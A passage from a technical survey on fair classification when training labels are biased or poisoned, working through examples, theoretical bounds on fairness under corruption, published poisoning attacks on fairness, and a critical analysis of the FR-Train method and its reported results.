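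Suppose 60 of the lender's 100 women actually repaid, as many as the men, but the records wrongly show 20 of them as defaults. A classifier that approves exactly the people who repaid satisfies parity and makes no mistakes. Measured against the records, its error is 0% for men and 20% for women, because approving the 20 wrongly recorded women counts as a mistake. These rates sum to the gap in recorded base rates, which is the minimum Zhao and Gordon's bound allows.

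Conditional alignment would make things worse here by pushing the correct classifier away from its correct decisions. Among applicants recorded as defaulters, that classifier approves 20 of the 60 women and none of the 40 men, so it violates equalized odds on the recorded labels. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it does not use Y.

*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) formalizes the situation by assuming that unbiased labels exist but are unknown, and that the recorded labels come from someone who may be biased but otherwise tries to be accurate. Testing the objection requires data with both kinds of label, which is rare. Defrance and colleagues include one such dataset in their benchmark of ten fairness methods, among them LAFTR. It contains both people's guesses about how students would do at school and the students' actual results, so researchers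 can train a method on the guesses and measure its accuracy and fairness against the actual results. However, the dataset has only 856 students, and the actual results may be biased too. *How to be fair?* cites controlled experiments, some on data with both kinds of label and some on simulated data, as confirmation that the trade-off is false.

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites other work that improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or accounting for bias in the existing data.

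How much of the measured loss is real depends on why the recorded base rates differ. For COMPAS, where the label is a new arrest, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) argues that recognizing the bias in the labels helps to resolve the apparent conflict. This argument is weaker for Adult, because women in the 1994 survey did earn less, perhaps for unfair reasons, and a classifier that predicts equal incomes will be wrong about what people earned. Label errors can also hide a difference. If the records had missed defaults mainly among women, the true base-rate gap would be larger than the recorded one, and the bound would understate the accuracy lost by enforcing parity.

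## How corrupted labels upset fair training

False labels distort what a classifier learns and its measured accuracy, and a fairness constraint can make both problems worse. Roh and colleagues illustrate this with ten loan applicants. Conversely, discarding suspected errors can make a classifier less fair.

### Ten loan applicants

Five men and five women apply for loans. Each has a single score, and the lender approves everyone above some threshold. The six applicants with the highest scores would repay, and they are four men and two women. Then somebody changes the labels of two of these men, the fifth and seventh from the bottom, to "default". The order of the sexes below is one that fits the published figures:

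| Applicant, by score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | W | M | W | W | M | W | M | M | W | M |
| Would repay | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Label after the flips | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

The lender trains one rule for accuracy alone and another that must also have a DI of 1. Accuracy here means agreement with the true outcomes:

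| | Approves | Accuracy | DI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, unconstrained rule | 5 to 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Clean labels, fair rule | 3 to 10 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Flipped labels, unconstrained rule | 6 to 10 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Flipped labels, fair rule | 9 and 10 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The flips cost the unconstrained rule 0.1 in accuracy and happen to improve its DI. The fair rule loses 0.2 and gains nothing.

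In this order, only three thresholds approve men and women at equal rates: the top two applicants, the top eight, or everyone. With clean labels, approving the top eight makes two mistakes and approving the top two makes four. After the flips, approving the top eight disagrees with four labels and approving the top two with only two. The fair rule therefore drops from eight approvals to two and refuses four people who would repay, while the unconstrained rule moves its threshold by only one place.

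The example depends partly on a tie between two rules. Approving only applicants 8 to 10 fits the flipped labels as well as approving 6 to 10, with one disagreement each, but the first rule has a true accuracy of 0.7 and a DI of 0.5. If unconstrained training had produced the first rule, it would have lost more accuracy than fair training did. So the example shows that a fairness constraint can worsen the effect of corrupted labels, but not that it always does.

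### Why corruption looks like bias

A fairness method uses inputs, groups and labels, which don't show why the groups differ. It therefore treats a gap caused by false labels like any other, and reduces accuracy to close it.

Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would repay, but the records wrongly show 20 of those 40 women as defaults. The recorded base rates are now 60% and 20%, so a classifier that satisfies demographic parity must disagree with at least 40 records, compared with 20 if the records were correct. Any common approval rate between 20% and 60% can achieve this minimum, so accuracy on the records can't show which rate is best. But approving 20 men and 20 women refuses 60 people who would repay, while approving 60 of each could be wrong about as few as 20 people.

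Roh and colleagues say that poisoning creates "more biased examples to fix" and makes the method overcorrect. This explanation fits the lender with 200 applicants better than it fits their own ten-person example. In that example, the flipped labels make the recorded base rates equal, at 40% each, and the damage comes from having so few fair thresholds to choose from.

Another experiment used a larger synthetic dataset in which 10% of the training labels were flipped, all in one group, with the flips chosen to hurt accuracy most. A classifier with a fairness penalty then had a clearly worse trade-off between accuracy and disparate impact (DI). FR-Train's own experiments repeat this comparison with several other fairness methods.

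### Cleaning that discards the smallest group

A common defence against false labels is to discard the examples that the classifier predicts worst. Iterative trimmed loss minimization (ITLM) repeats this during training. If a fraction τ of the n labels is clean, ITLM selects the τn examples with the lowest loss, trains on them, then selects again with the updated classifier.

A record can have a high loss because its label is false or because the person belongs to a small group whose pattern the classifier has not learned. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of only 0.3 for people in such a group. Their loss is −ln 0.3 = 1.20. For a typical person in the majority, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.65, so if somebody flips that person's label, the loss is −ln 0.35 = 1.05. ITLM would discard the small group's correct records before the majority's false ones.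 The next classifier would then have even fewer examples of the small group to learn from.

Roh, Whang and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training*, found these conditions in COMPAS. They divided the people into four sets by gender and by whether police had arrested them again. The smallest set had the highest average loss throughout the training of a logistic regression. They then flipped varying shares of the training labels and compared ordinary training with ITLM, which they supplied with the true share of clean labels. ITLM raised accuracy, especially when more labels were flipped, but it also widened the gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds.

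This result comes from a single dataset and a simple classifier. Still, ITLM was given the amount of noise, which a real user would have to estimate, so the loss of fairness does not come from a wrong guess about it. To prevent this loss, the paper limits how far selection can shift the balance between groups. *GFLC* (2025) instead corrects suspicious labels without discarding them, and takes fairness into account when it does so.

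### Attacks aimed at fairness

Attackers who poison data usually want to lower accuracy, but some may want to make a classifier unfair. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, designed training examples that lower the DI. On synthetic data and COMPAS, the attack made classifiers considerably less fair and had a smaller effect on accuracy. An ordinary attack on accuracy affected fairness much less. The fairness attack also worked when the attacker had only similar data and a substitute model, but this version became erratic and noticeably reduced accuracy when more than about 20% of the examples were poisoned. The attack transferred well to several other kinds of classifier but had less effect on decision trees and random forests. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020) added two more attacks, one of which lets the attacker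 choose how much accuracy to give up for unfairness.

A fairness constraint does not necessarily protect against such attacks. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, attacked classifiers trained for equalized odds. In the weaker version of their attack, the attacker cannot change any label or input and can only choose which genuine records to add. The table gives the gap between Black and white defendants on clean COMPAS test data, in percentage points, after the attacker added records equal to 10% of the training set. The gap is the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates, averaged over 100 runs:

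| Added records | Unconstrained | Gap limited to 10 in training | Gap limited to 1 in training | Gap of 0 in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| Random, with flipped labels | 23 | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| Genuine, chosen to hurt an unconstrained classifier | 26 | 19 | 30 | 27 |
| Genuine, chosen to hurt a fair classifier | not tested | 29 | 37 | 53 |

Random label flips had little effect. Under the strongest attack, however, every fair classifier had a wider gap than the unconstrained one, and stricter constraints during training led to wider gaps on new data.

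The chosen records came mostly from the smallest combination of race and label, Black defendants with a positive label. An unconstrained classifier effectively ignored the added records, getting almost all of them wrong. A fair classifier cannot do that, because a few records can change a small group's error rate considerably, and the fairness constraint then forces the classifier to match that rate in the other group. The attack therefore reduced accuracy mainly for the white majority when the classifier was fair, and mainly for the minority when it was unconstrained. With twice as many added records, the fair classifiers were barely more accurate than one that always predicts the more common label.

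The attack was easier than it would usually be because Chang and colleagues removed hard-to-predict records from the training and test data but let the attacker add them back. They also tested only logistic regression, with fairness methods that don't use a discriminator. The same weakness probably affects discriminators that give each group equal weight, such as LAFTR's, because each record in a small group then has more influence.

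Newer attacks need less knowledge of the target. In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) describe one that works on a wide range of models and in several cases produces the largest possible gap, often reducing accuracy only slightly more than earlier attacks do. They also prove that an attacker who can add unlimited records can make a simple probabilistic classifier (naive Bayes) predict nothing but a person's group. However, they attacked only models trained without a fairness method, so their results don't show whether fair training would have helped.

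Defences that look for unusual contributions work less well when the honest data are already unfair. *Fairis* (2026) protects collaborative training, where several participants train one model together, by giving less weight to participants who make the model unfair. With one attacker among three participants, it reduced the honest participants' equalized odds gap on German Credit from 0.390 to 0.364. On Adult it gave them no advantage, because their own models were so unfair that the attacker's did not stand out.

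### How much corruption forces how much unfairness

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, proved limits that hold for every learning method, whereas experiments can show only that particular attacks succeed against particular methods. In their model, the attacker gains control of each training record with probability α. The attacker can replace those records with anything, and knows the learning method and the rest of the data.

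Let P₀ and P₁ be the shares of the smaller and larger group. Konstantinov and Lampert show that there are sets of decision rules for which any learning method can fail. For some population, with a probability of at least one half, the method picks a rule that is worse than the best available one by at least

min{α/(1 − α), 2P₀P₁} in error, and

min{α/(2P₀P₁(1 − α)), 1} in the demographic parity gap.

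More training data does not help. The formulas give these minimum increases in the parity gap, in percentage points:

| Smaller group's share | 1% corrupted | 5% corrupted | 10% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 11 | 22 |
| 10% | 6 | 29 | 62 |
| 5% | 11 | 55 | 100 |

Error increases by about 1, 5 and 11 points in the three columns, almost regardless of group size. But the damage to fairness is roughly proportional to α/P₀, so small groups are at much greater risk.

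The proof constructs two populations that the attacker can make look identical. Suppose 1,000 genuine records cover four types of applicant, and 10% of the applicants are women:

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 850 men who repay | 850 men who repay |
| Type 2 | 50 women who default | 50 women who default |
| Type 3 | 50 women who repay | 50 men who default |
| Type 4 | 50 men who default | 50 women who repay |

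The lender must choose between approving types 1 and 3, which is perfect in the first population, and approving types 1 and 4, which is perfect in the second. The attacker adds 100 false records, so α is 1/11. In the first population, these are 50 type 3 men who default and 50 type 4 women who repay. In the second, they are 50 type 3 women who repay and 50 type 4 men who default. Both datasets now contain the same 1,100 records, so any method has at least a 50% chance of choosing the wrong rule in one of the populations. The wrong rule misjudges 100 of the 1,000 genuine applicants. It also approves every man and no women, a gap of 100 points, whereas the right rule approves 94% of men and 50% of women, a gap of 44 points.

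The construction depends on the lender having only these two rules. A rule that could also use sex would make no errors in either population, because among types 3 and 4 all the women repay and all the men default.

For equal opportunity, the relevant share is people who are in the smaller group and have a positive label. In the Adult test set, these are high-earning women, who make up only 3.6% of people. For some population with Adult's proportions, corrupting 1% of the records can force the true positive gap up by 14 points and the demographic parity gap up by 2. Corrupting about 7% can force the true positive gap to its maximum.

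Konstantinov and Lampert also prove that an attacker can widen the parity gap without reducing accuracy. In some cases the method returns a rule as accurate as any available but with a parity gap at least α/(2P₀) larger than necessary, where α is the fraction of data corrupted and P₀ is the group's share of the population. For a group that makes up 10% of the population, 1% corruption adds at least 5 percentage points to the gap. A lender that checks only accuracy would not notice, even with perfect test data.

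They show that these limits are tight up to constant factors, because minimizing error plus a weighted fairness gap on the corrupted data achieves the same order of loss, given enough data. But the constants are large. With 1% corruption, a group of 10% and equal weights, the lower bound on the increase in error plus gap is about 7 points and the upper bound is about 95, so the theory gives the lender in this case almost no assurance.

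### Whether later theory narrows the limits

Purely random label errors are much less harmful than an attack, as Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. If every label has the same probability η of being flipped, with η below one half, a classifier with true error e disagrees with a fraction η + (1 − 2η)e of the labels on average. This fraction falls as e falls, so with enough data the most accurate classifier still disagrees with the fewest labels.

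This reassurance depends on the errors being spread evenly. van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, compares errors spread over everyone with the same average error concentrated in one group. Here the errors are in the information the lender uses for its decisions. Suppose the lender sees only a credit report, which says whether the applicant will repay. If the report is wrong for 10% of both men and women, approving applicants with good reports satisfies equalized odds. Now suppose it is always right for men but wrong for 20% of women. Let p₁ be the probability of approval after a good report and p₀ the probability after a bad one. Men who would repay are approved with probability p₁, and women who would repay with probability 0.8p₁ + 0.2p₀. Equalized odds requires these to be equal, which happens only if p₁ = p₀, so the lender has to ignore the report. This widens the known limits for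 equalized odds, since it requires no attacker. It assumes that the decision can't depend on sex. Otherwise the lender could reverse 20% of the men's reports at random and satisfy equalized odds with an error of 20%.

On accuracy, Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, found more favourable limits for classifiers that can use the group and make some random decisions. For each group, such a classifier ignores its usual rule with some probability and tosses a weighted coin instead. The accuracy lost to the attacker then depends on the fairness measure:

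- For demographic parity it is at most of order α, which is the best possible even without a fairness constraint.
- For equal opportunity it is of order √α, and no method can do better in the worst case. If α is 1%, √α is 10%.
- For equalized odds it can be a constant that does not shrink with α.

Equalized odds does worst because an attacker can make the labels in a very small group look unrelated to its members' other features. No rule can then separate positive from negative cases in that group, and the constraint forces the classifier to do equally badly on the large group.

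These results narrow the limits on accuracy much more than those on fairness, because Blum and colleagues require the classifier to be fair only on the corrupted data. By their formula, corrupting 1% of the data can change the measured approval rate of a group that makes up 10% of it by up to 9 points. A classifier that looks perfectly fair in training may therefore have a gap of about that size on the uncorrupted data. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) also improves only the limits on accuracy. It proves that a learner that knows how the unlabelled inputs are distributed can keep its error rate to about the fraction of records corrupted, even if an attacker chooses which ones.

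The limits for small groups therefore still apply to a learner with a single dataset of unknown quality. Konstantinov and Lampert point out that their proof does not cover a learner that also has a small trusted dataset, and they cite FR-Train as evidence that such data can help.

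## FR-Train: a second discriminator for corrupted data

FR-Train assumes that the lender has a small, clean validation set with trusted labels as well as a large, possibly poisoned training set. Roh and colleagues use the clean set to train another discriminator, which compares it with the training data. Whang and colleagues argue against cleaning the training data first and then applying an ordinary fairness method, because a technique built only for cleaning or only for fairness can't easily tell poisoning from bias and "ends up removing all or none of the problematic data". This claim is an intuition, and it seems too strong. When Roh, Whang and colleagues tried ITLM on COMPAS, it raised accuracy, so it must have removed some of the harm, though it also widened the gaps between groups.

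### What each network receives

| Network | Input | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | An applicant's record X | The outcome Y |
| Fairness discriminator | The prediction Ŷ | The group A |
| Robustness discriminator | A training record with its prediction, (X, Ŷ), or a clean record with its true label, (X, Y) | Which of the two sets the pair came from |

The fairness discriminator is the one from adversarial debiasing. Its only input is Ŷ, so FR-Train makes the predictions group-invariant but not the classifier's hidden layers, and LAFTR's bound doesn't apply.

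The robustness discriminator resembles the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, with clean pairs as the real samples. An image generator produces the whole sample, but FR-Train's classifier supplies only the predicted label in each pair and can't change inputs such as the applicant's income or postcode.

### One batch, step by step

Suppose a training batch includes a man recorded as having repaid. The classifier gives him a repayment probability of 0.8, so his classification loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22.

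The fairness discriminator receives the classifier's output of 0.8 and assigns probability 0.6 to "man", which is correct, so its loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.51. The robustness discriminator receives his record together with the 0.8 and assigns probability 0.3 to the pair being clean. The record comes from the training set, so the correct label is "training" and the loss is −ln(1 − 0.3) = 0.36. This discriminator also receives some clean records with their true labels, and it should assign a high probability to those being clean. Both discriminators' weights are then updated to lower their losses, while the classifier's weights stay frozen.

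After three or five such rounds, FR-Train freezes the discriminators' weights and the classifier takes one step to lower the 0.22 and raise the 0.51 and the 0.36. The clean records don't contribute directly to this step because their pairs contain no classifier output. They affect the classifier only through what the robustness discriminator has learned from their labels.

FR-Train pre-trains the classifier on the labels alone. Otherwise, the robustness discriminator would start by learning to recognize an untrained classifier's random predictions, which would do little to help it detect corrupted labels.

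Training is still unstable. *Final Project*, a student presentation that reran FR-Train on synthetic data, found that accuracy and DI fluctuated between iterations and attributed this to competition between the networks. This is weak evidence on its own, but it fits what the FFB benchmark found for adversarial debiasing.

### The theorem for robustness

Roh and colleagues reuse their formula for mutual information, with the group replaced by the source of the data. Let V be 1 for a clean pair and 0 for a training pair. Let U be the outcome written in the pair, which is the true label Y if V = 1 and the prediction Ŷ if V = 0. If both sets count equally, V is a fair coin toss with an entropy of 1 bit, and

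I(V; X, U) = max over D of { ½ E[log₂ D(X, Y) | clean] + ½ E[log₂(1 − D(X, Ŷ)) | training] } + 1,

where D is the probability that the pair is clean. The proof is the same as for the fairness discriminator, and the best D is again a true share, here that of clean pairs among all pairs with the same values.

The mutual information is zero exactly when the two sets of pairs have the same distribution. Whang and colleagues call this "perfect robustness". Here is how it works for one type of applicant. Of every 100 such applicants 90 would repay, but somebody has changed 40 of those labels, so the training records show only 50 repayments. A classifier that fits the records predicts 50%. (Treat Ŷ for now as a yes or no drawn with the predicted probability.) The clean set contains 90% repayments for this type, so the best discriminator answers

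0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64 for a pair marked "repaid" and 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 for one marked "defaulted".

Pairs of this type carry 0.147 bits of information about which set they came from. The classifier can reduce this by predicting "repaid" more often, and the information falls to zero at 90%.

The theorem establishes what the robustness discriminator's best score measures, but nothing guarantees that training reaches the minimum, or that a classifier at the minimum of the full objective has recovered from the poisoning. *Final Project* says that the discriminator has no theoretical guarantee, which is right only in this narrower sense.

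### The full objective

FR-Train minimizes the classification loss and both amounts of mutual information together. With λ_f as the weight on fairness and λ_r as the weight on robustness, one can write the classifier's objective as

(1 − λ_f − λ_r) L_P − λ_f L_A − λ_r L_V,

where L_V is the robustness discriminator's loss, averaged equally over the two sets. Setting λ_r to zero gives adversarial debiasing without the projection.

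L_P still measures agreement with the recorded labels, including the false ones, so the first and last terms favor different predictions wherever somebody has tampered with the data. If we leave out the fairness term and let the prediction for the applicants above take any value, the best prediction with equal weights on L_P and L_V is 59%, much closer to the false 50% than to the true 90%. With nine times as much weight on L_V as on L_P, it is 79%. Matching alone therefore corrects the labels only partly unless λ_r is very large, which makes the classifier depend almost entirely on a discriminator trained on few clean examples.

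### Re-weighting the training examples

FR-Train also uses the robustness discriminator to reduce the influence of suspicious training examples. It multiplies each example's loss by a weight, which is higher for examples that look cleaner. Whang and colleagues explain that the weights are useless at first, because the discriminator is still inaccurate, and become useful as it improves.

A weight with this behaviour is

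w = (1 − c) + c·d,

where d is the discriminator's probability that the example is clean and c, between 0 and 1, expresses how far to trust it. If c is 0 every example has a weight of 1, and if c is 1 the weight is d itself. To make c rise as the discriminator improves, one can compare the two losses, for instance with

c = 1 / (1 + exp(3 − L_P / L_V)).

Suppose L_P is 0.5. A discriminator that only guesses has an L_V of 0.69, and a good one might have 0.1:

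| Robustness discriminator | c | Weight if d = 0.2 | Weight if d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing (L_V = 0.69) | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Accurate (L_V = 0.1) | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

The order of the ratio is easy to get wrong. If it were L_V / L_P, c would fall from 0.17 to 0.06 as the discriminator improved, switching the weighting off just when it became informative.

Even with the ratio the right way up, re-weighting is in tension with matching. If the classifier achieves perfect robustness by making the two sets of pairs indistinguishable, the discriminator can only guess, L_V returns to 0.69, and nearly every weight returns to about 1. The false labels then regain their full influence on L_P, so the weights can matter only while the matching is incomplete. This is a deduction from the design, and an experiment could show that the incomplete stage lasts long enough for the weights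 to help.

### The weights don't depend on the recorded label

Roh and colleagues say the robustness discriminator can "identify poisoned data", but its inputs suggest it does this less directly than the phrase implies. For a training example, it receives the prediction but not the recorded label. Two applicants with identical records get identical predictions and therefore identical weights, even if one label is true and the other is false.

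In the example with 40 changed labels, the pairs have an average d of 0.40 when the classifier predicts 50%, compared with 0.50 for a type of applicant with no corruption. Even at c = 1, re-weighting would reduce this type's influence by only about a fifth relative to the uncorrupted type. Half of the labels would be "defaulted" both before and after weighting. The weights weaken L_P for this type as a whole, so the matching term and the patterns learned from other applicants count for more.

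If the weights were instead computed by giving the discriminator the recorded label, then while the predictions still matched the records, "repaid" would get a weight of 0.64 and "defaulted" 0.17, raising the weighted share of repayments from 50% to 79%. Using the odds d/(1 − d) as the weight would give 1.8 and 0.2, and restore the share to exactly 90%. Weighting by the recorded label would be much closer to identifying poisoned data, but it would need a discriminator trained on recorded labels, because the one in FR-Train would stop giving these weights as the predictions improved.

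A very flexible classifier is a partial exception. If it memorizes each training label, its predictions reproduce the labels, so the discriminator receives them indirectly. This requires records distinct enough to memorize individually, and a simple logistic regression can't do it.

FR-Train also poses a risk to small groups, similar to the one with ITLM. If the classifier has not yet learned a small group's pattern, its predictions for that group will look unlike the clean labels, and the group's correct examples will get low weights. FR-Train has some protection that ITLM lacks, because the matching term pushes those predictions toward the clean labels, but this works only if the clean set includes enough of the group's members.

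### When the clean set comes from another population

Matching removes corruption only if the clean set comes from the same population as the training data would have without the corruption. The chain rule for mutual information splits what the robustness discriminator can detect into two parts:

I(V; X, U) = I(V; X) + I(V; U | X).

The first part depends only on the applicants' records, so the classifier cannot change it. It is zero if both sets come from the same population and nobody has altered the inputs. The second part is the difference between predictions and clean labels among applicants with the same record, and FR-Train needs to reduce this part.

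Suppose half of the applicants in the training set live in cities, but the lender collected 80% of its clean records from city branches. The discriminator can then use residence alone to help distinguish the two sets. Its optimal estimates of the probability that a record is clean are 0.8/1.3 = 0.62 for a city applicant and 0.2/0.7 = 0.29 for a rural one. Residence carries 0.073 bits about the source even if every label in both sets is correct. The classifier can't reduce this information, so L_V stays below 0.69 however good the predictions are, and a lender could mistake the low L_V for a sign of poisoning.

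The weights also respond to the mismatch. At c = 1, rural examples count for less than half as much as city ones, and the weighted training set is 68% urban. This might be desirable if the clean set represents future customers better than the training set does. But if the clean set has more city examples only because city branches were easier to check, the weights introduce a bias that was not in the training data. If rural applicants belong disproportionately to one ethnic group, the bias falls on that group.

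A difference in the second part does more damage. Suppose the training records correctly show that 90% of some type of applicant repay in a normal year, but the lender assembled its clean set in a recession, when only 70% repaid. The discriminator treats the normal-year predictions as if they came from poisoned data, and the classifier's predictions move toward 70%. The same happens if the people who checked the clean labels applied a stricter definition of default than the clerks did. The objective does not distinguish false training labels from true ones that follow a different rule than the clean set.

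The clean set thus avoids the impossibility result of Konstantinov and Lampert only under the added assumption that it comes from the right population. With a trusted sample from that population, a learner can tell apart the two look-alike populations in their result, but a sample from some third population might suggest either one.

### When the two discriminators disagree

Trusted labels may be correct and still have different base rates across groups. If 60% of men and 40% of women in the clean set repaid, the robustness discriminator pushes the classifier toward positive predictions at those rates, while the fairness discriminator pushes it toward equal rates. Under demographic parity, both objectives can reach zero only if the base rates in the clean set are equal. The same conflict underlies Zhao and Gordon's bound, but here it arises between two parts of the training objective, even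 without the classification loss.

A simplified case gives an idea of the compromise. Let the two groups be equally large, leave out L_P, and let the robustness discriminator see only the group and the outcome. Predictions at the clean rates have no information about their source but carry 0.029 bits about sex. Approving 50% of each group carries no information about sex but 0.007 bits about the source. Between these points, the objective is lowest at the following rates:

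| Weights | Men approved | Women approved | DI |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ_r = λ_f | 52% | 48% | 0.92 |
| λ_r = 4λ_f | 55% | 45% | 0.82 |
| λ_f = 0 | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |

With equal weights, the fairness term mostly determines the result. Moving from equal rates to 52% and 48% adds about 0.001 bits of information about sex and removes about 0.003 bits about the source, but each further step adds more about sex than it removes about the source. In a real network, L_P also affects the rates, usually pulling them toward the recorded base rates. The discriminator also receives the rest of the record, so it can detect the adjustment more precisely, even without A if other columns predict it.

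So a user can't set the two weights separately. Raising λ_r to deal with heavier poisoning also weakens the effect of λ_f, and the lender may have to raise both. Since the weights in the objective add up to 1, this leaves less for L_P. FR-Train is still coherent, because the two weights set how far the predictions may depart from the clean labels for the sake of parity. But "indistinguishable from clean data" can't be the literal goal when the fairness goal is parity.

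The equalized odds version avoids the conflict if the records determine the outcome, because a perfect classifier then satisfies both discriminators. The conflict returns if outcomes are partly unpredictable. In the extreme case where sex is the only useful information in a record, matching the clean labels means approving 60% of men and 40% of women at random. The true positive rates are then also 60% and 40%, while equalized odds requires them to be equal.

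Equalized odds also remains vulnerable to false labels in FR-Train, because the fairness discriminator receives the recorded Y for each training example. Re-weighting the examples helps only partly, since the weights can't separate false labels from true ones among similar applicants.

Very unbalanced data make λ_f harder to choose. *Final Project* generated 1,000 random samples and reports that, in extreme cases, mutual information could be small even when fairness was poor, as with the lender that approves 1% of women and 2% of men. For such data, λ_f may need to be larger than the discriminator's loss suggests.

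### Probabilities against yes-or-no labels

The theorem treats both predictions and labels as yes-or-no values. In training, however, the classifier outputs a number such as 0.8, while a label in the clean set is exactly 0 or 1. A discriminator with enough capacity could separate the sets perfectly by checking whether the last entry is a whole number, without learning anything about corruption.

The mismatch may be even wider if the robustness discriminator receives logits, the classifier's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. Logits have no upper or lower limit (a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a logit of 2.2), so the discriminator would be comparing them with labels on a different scale. According to *Final Project*, the fairness discriminator does receive logits, but this is harmless because it compares one group's scores with another's, and both have the same form.

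A classifier trained against such a discriminator can reduce its adversarial loss by making its outputs look like labels. It would push a predicted probability of 0.7 toward 1 even if only 70% of the applicants with that prediction repay. This makes its predictions overconfident without correcting any false label, and L_P counteracts it only as much as its weight allows.

A weaker discriminator, such as a linear one that adds up its inputs with fixed weights, hides the problem because it can't single out values between 0 and 1. But it can't detect many label flips either. If somebody flips equal numbers of labels in both directions, the overall share of repayments stays the same, and only the relation between the records and the labels changes. To detect this, a discriminator has to use the label and the record together, like the one that had to multiply two numbers to recognize sex. A hidden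 layer makes that possible, but it can also learn to recognize values between 0 and 1.

Rounding the predictions to 0 or 1 doesn't solve this problem. Rounded predictions give the classifier no useful gradient. Also, if 70% of one type of applicant repay, a rounded classifier approves all of them. The discriminator will then detect that the classifier's pairs for these applicants never show a default, even though no rule based on the same records could make fewer mistakes.

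A cleaner solution is to give the discriminator only whole labels and to average over them. For a training record x with predicted probability p, one calculates its answers for both possible outcomes, and replaces the training part of the score with

p·log(1 − D(x, 1)) + (1 − p)·log(1 − D(x, 0)).

This is the expected score for a label drawn with probability p, so the theorem applies unchanged, and the expression changes smoothly with p. In the example with changed labels, D(x, 1) was 0.64 and D(x, 0) was 0.17. The first logarithm is then lower than the second, so the classifier can lower the score by raising p, which is the correct direction. At the minimum, p equals the true share of repayments among applicants with that record, which is 0.9 in the example. The discriminator receives only labels of 0 or 1, so it can't identify predictions by their fractional values.

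## FR-Train's results on poisoned data

Roh and colleagues tested FR-Train on synthetic data, COMPAS and Adult, again flipping 10% of the training labels within one group to reduce accuracy as much as possible. They used small networks. They left the test labels unchanged, so accuracy here means agreement with the original records.

The experiments compared FR-Train with three fairness methods that have no defence against false labels: adversarial debiasing, Fairness Constraints and Label Bias Correction. Fairness Constraints limits the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the classifier's output. Label Bias Correction, from *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, re-weights the training examples to undo an assumed bias in their labels.

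### Accuracy on Adult

On Adult, poisoning hurt adversarial debiasing far more than FR-Train:

| | Accuracy, clean labels | Accuracy, poisoned labels | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | 76.7% | 56.3% | −20.4 |
| FR-Train | 82.4% | 80.9% | −1.5 |
| Predicting a low income for everyone | about 76% | about 76% | 0 |

(Some of the percentage changes printed in the paper don't match its tables, so it is safer to compare the accuracies themselves.)

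The last row makes the comparison look less impressive, because adversarial debiasing was barely more accurate than a constant prediction even with clean labels. With the same method, Zhang and colleagues had reached 84.5% (for equalized odds) and Fairlearn's tuned example 80.6% (for parity). FR-Train without its robustness discriminator is close to adversarial debiasing, so its lead of almost six points on clean data suggests that the baseline was poorly tuned. Poor tuning is less likely to explain the further 20 points that adversarial debiasing lost when the data was poisoned.

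Chang and colleagues' attacks on COMPAS independently support the claim that poisoned data harms fair training more than unconstrained training. Their fair classifiers lost noticeably more accuracy than unconstrained ones, and a stricter fairness constraint made the drop larger. These fair classifiers had no discriminator, so the problem is not limited to adversarial debiasing.

### What the robustness discriminator and the weights contribute

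On poisoned COMPAS data, Roh and colleagues removed parts of FR-Train to measure their effect:

| Version of FR-Train | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Without the robustness discriminator | 58.0% |
| With it, but without re-weighting | 62.4% |
| With both | 67.0% |

Matching the predictions to the clean labels added 4.4 points, and re-weighting the training examples added another 4.6, about half of the recovery. Evidently, either the weights had enough influence before the training and clean sets became indistinguishable, or the sets never became that similar.

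The experiment doesn't show why the weights help. If the discriminator recognizes predictions partly by their fractional values, it will give the lowest probabilities of being clean to examples the classifier is unsure about. Re-weighting would then reduce the influence of ambiguous examples, whether or not their labels had been changed. A version with re-weighting but no matching term would have tested whether the weights alone achieve most of the recovery.

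### How much the COMPAS result varies

The 67.0% for the full method is somewhat above FR-Train's mean accuracy on poisoned COMPAS, which was 65.3% over ten random seeds. (The paper gives the spread as half a standard deviation, which makes the results look more stable than the usual notation would.) Using this mean instead of the 67.0%, re-weighting adds only 2.9 points, or about 40% of the recovery. This estimate is rough because the other two versions' averages might also differ from the figures used here.

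Roh and colleagues ran FR-Train again in 2021 for *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training*, using five seeds and two kinds of label flipping. Its accuracy on COMPAS was between 59.7% and 62.0%. Always predicting "no new arrest" would score about 53%, so FR-Train beat that baseline by 7 to 9 points, compared with 14 for the headline figure. The later study used logistic regression throughout, which may explain some of the difference.

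Label Bias Correction is a more serious problem for the COMPAS result, because it matched FR-Train on the poisoned data without using any clean labels. The attack may have suited Label Bias Correction, since labels flipped in only one group resemble the biased labels that the method is designed to correct. But Roh and colleagues chose this attack, and its results on COMPAS don't show that a user needs a clean set. The case for FR-Train is better on Adult, where it lost little accuracy.

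### Cleaning first and training fairly afterwards

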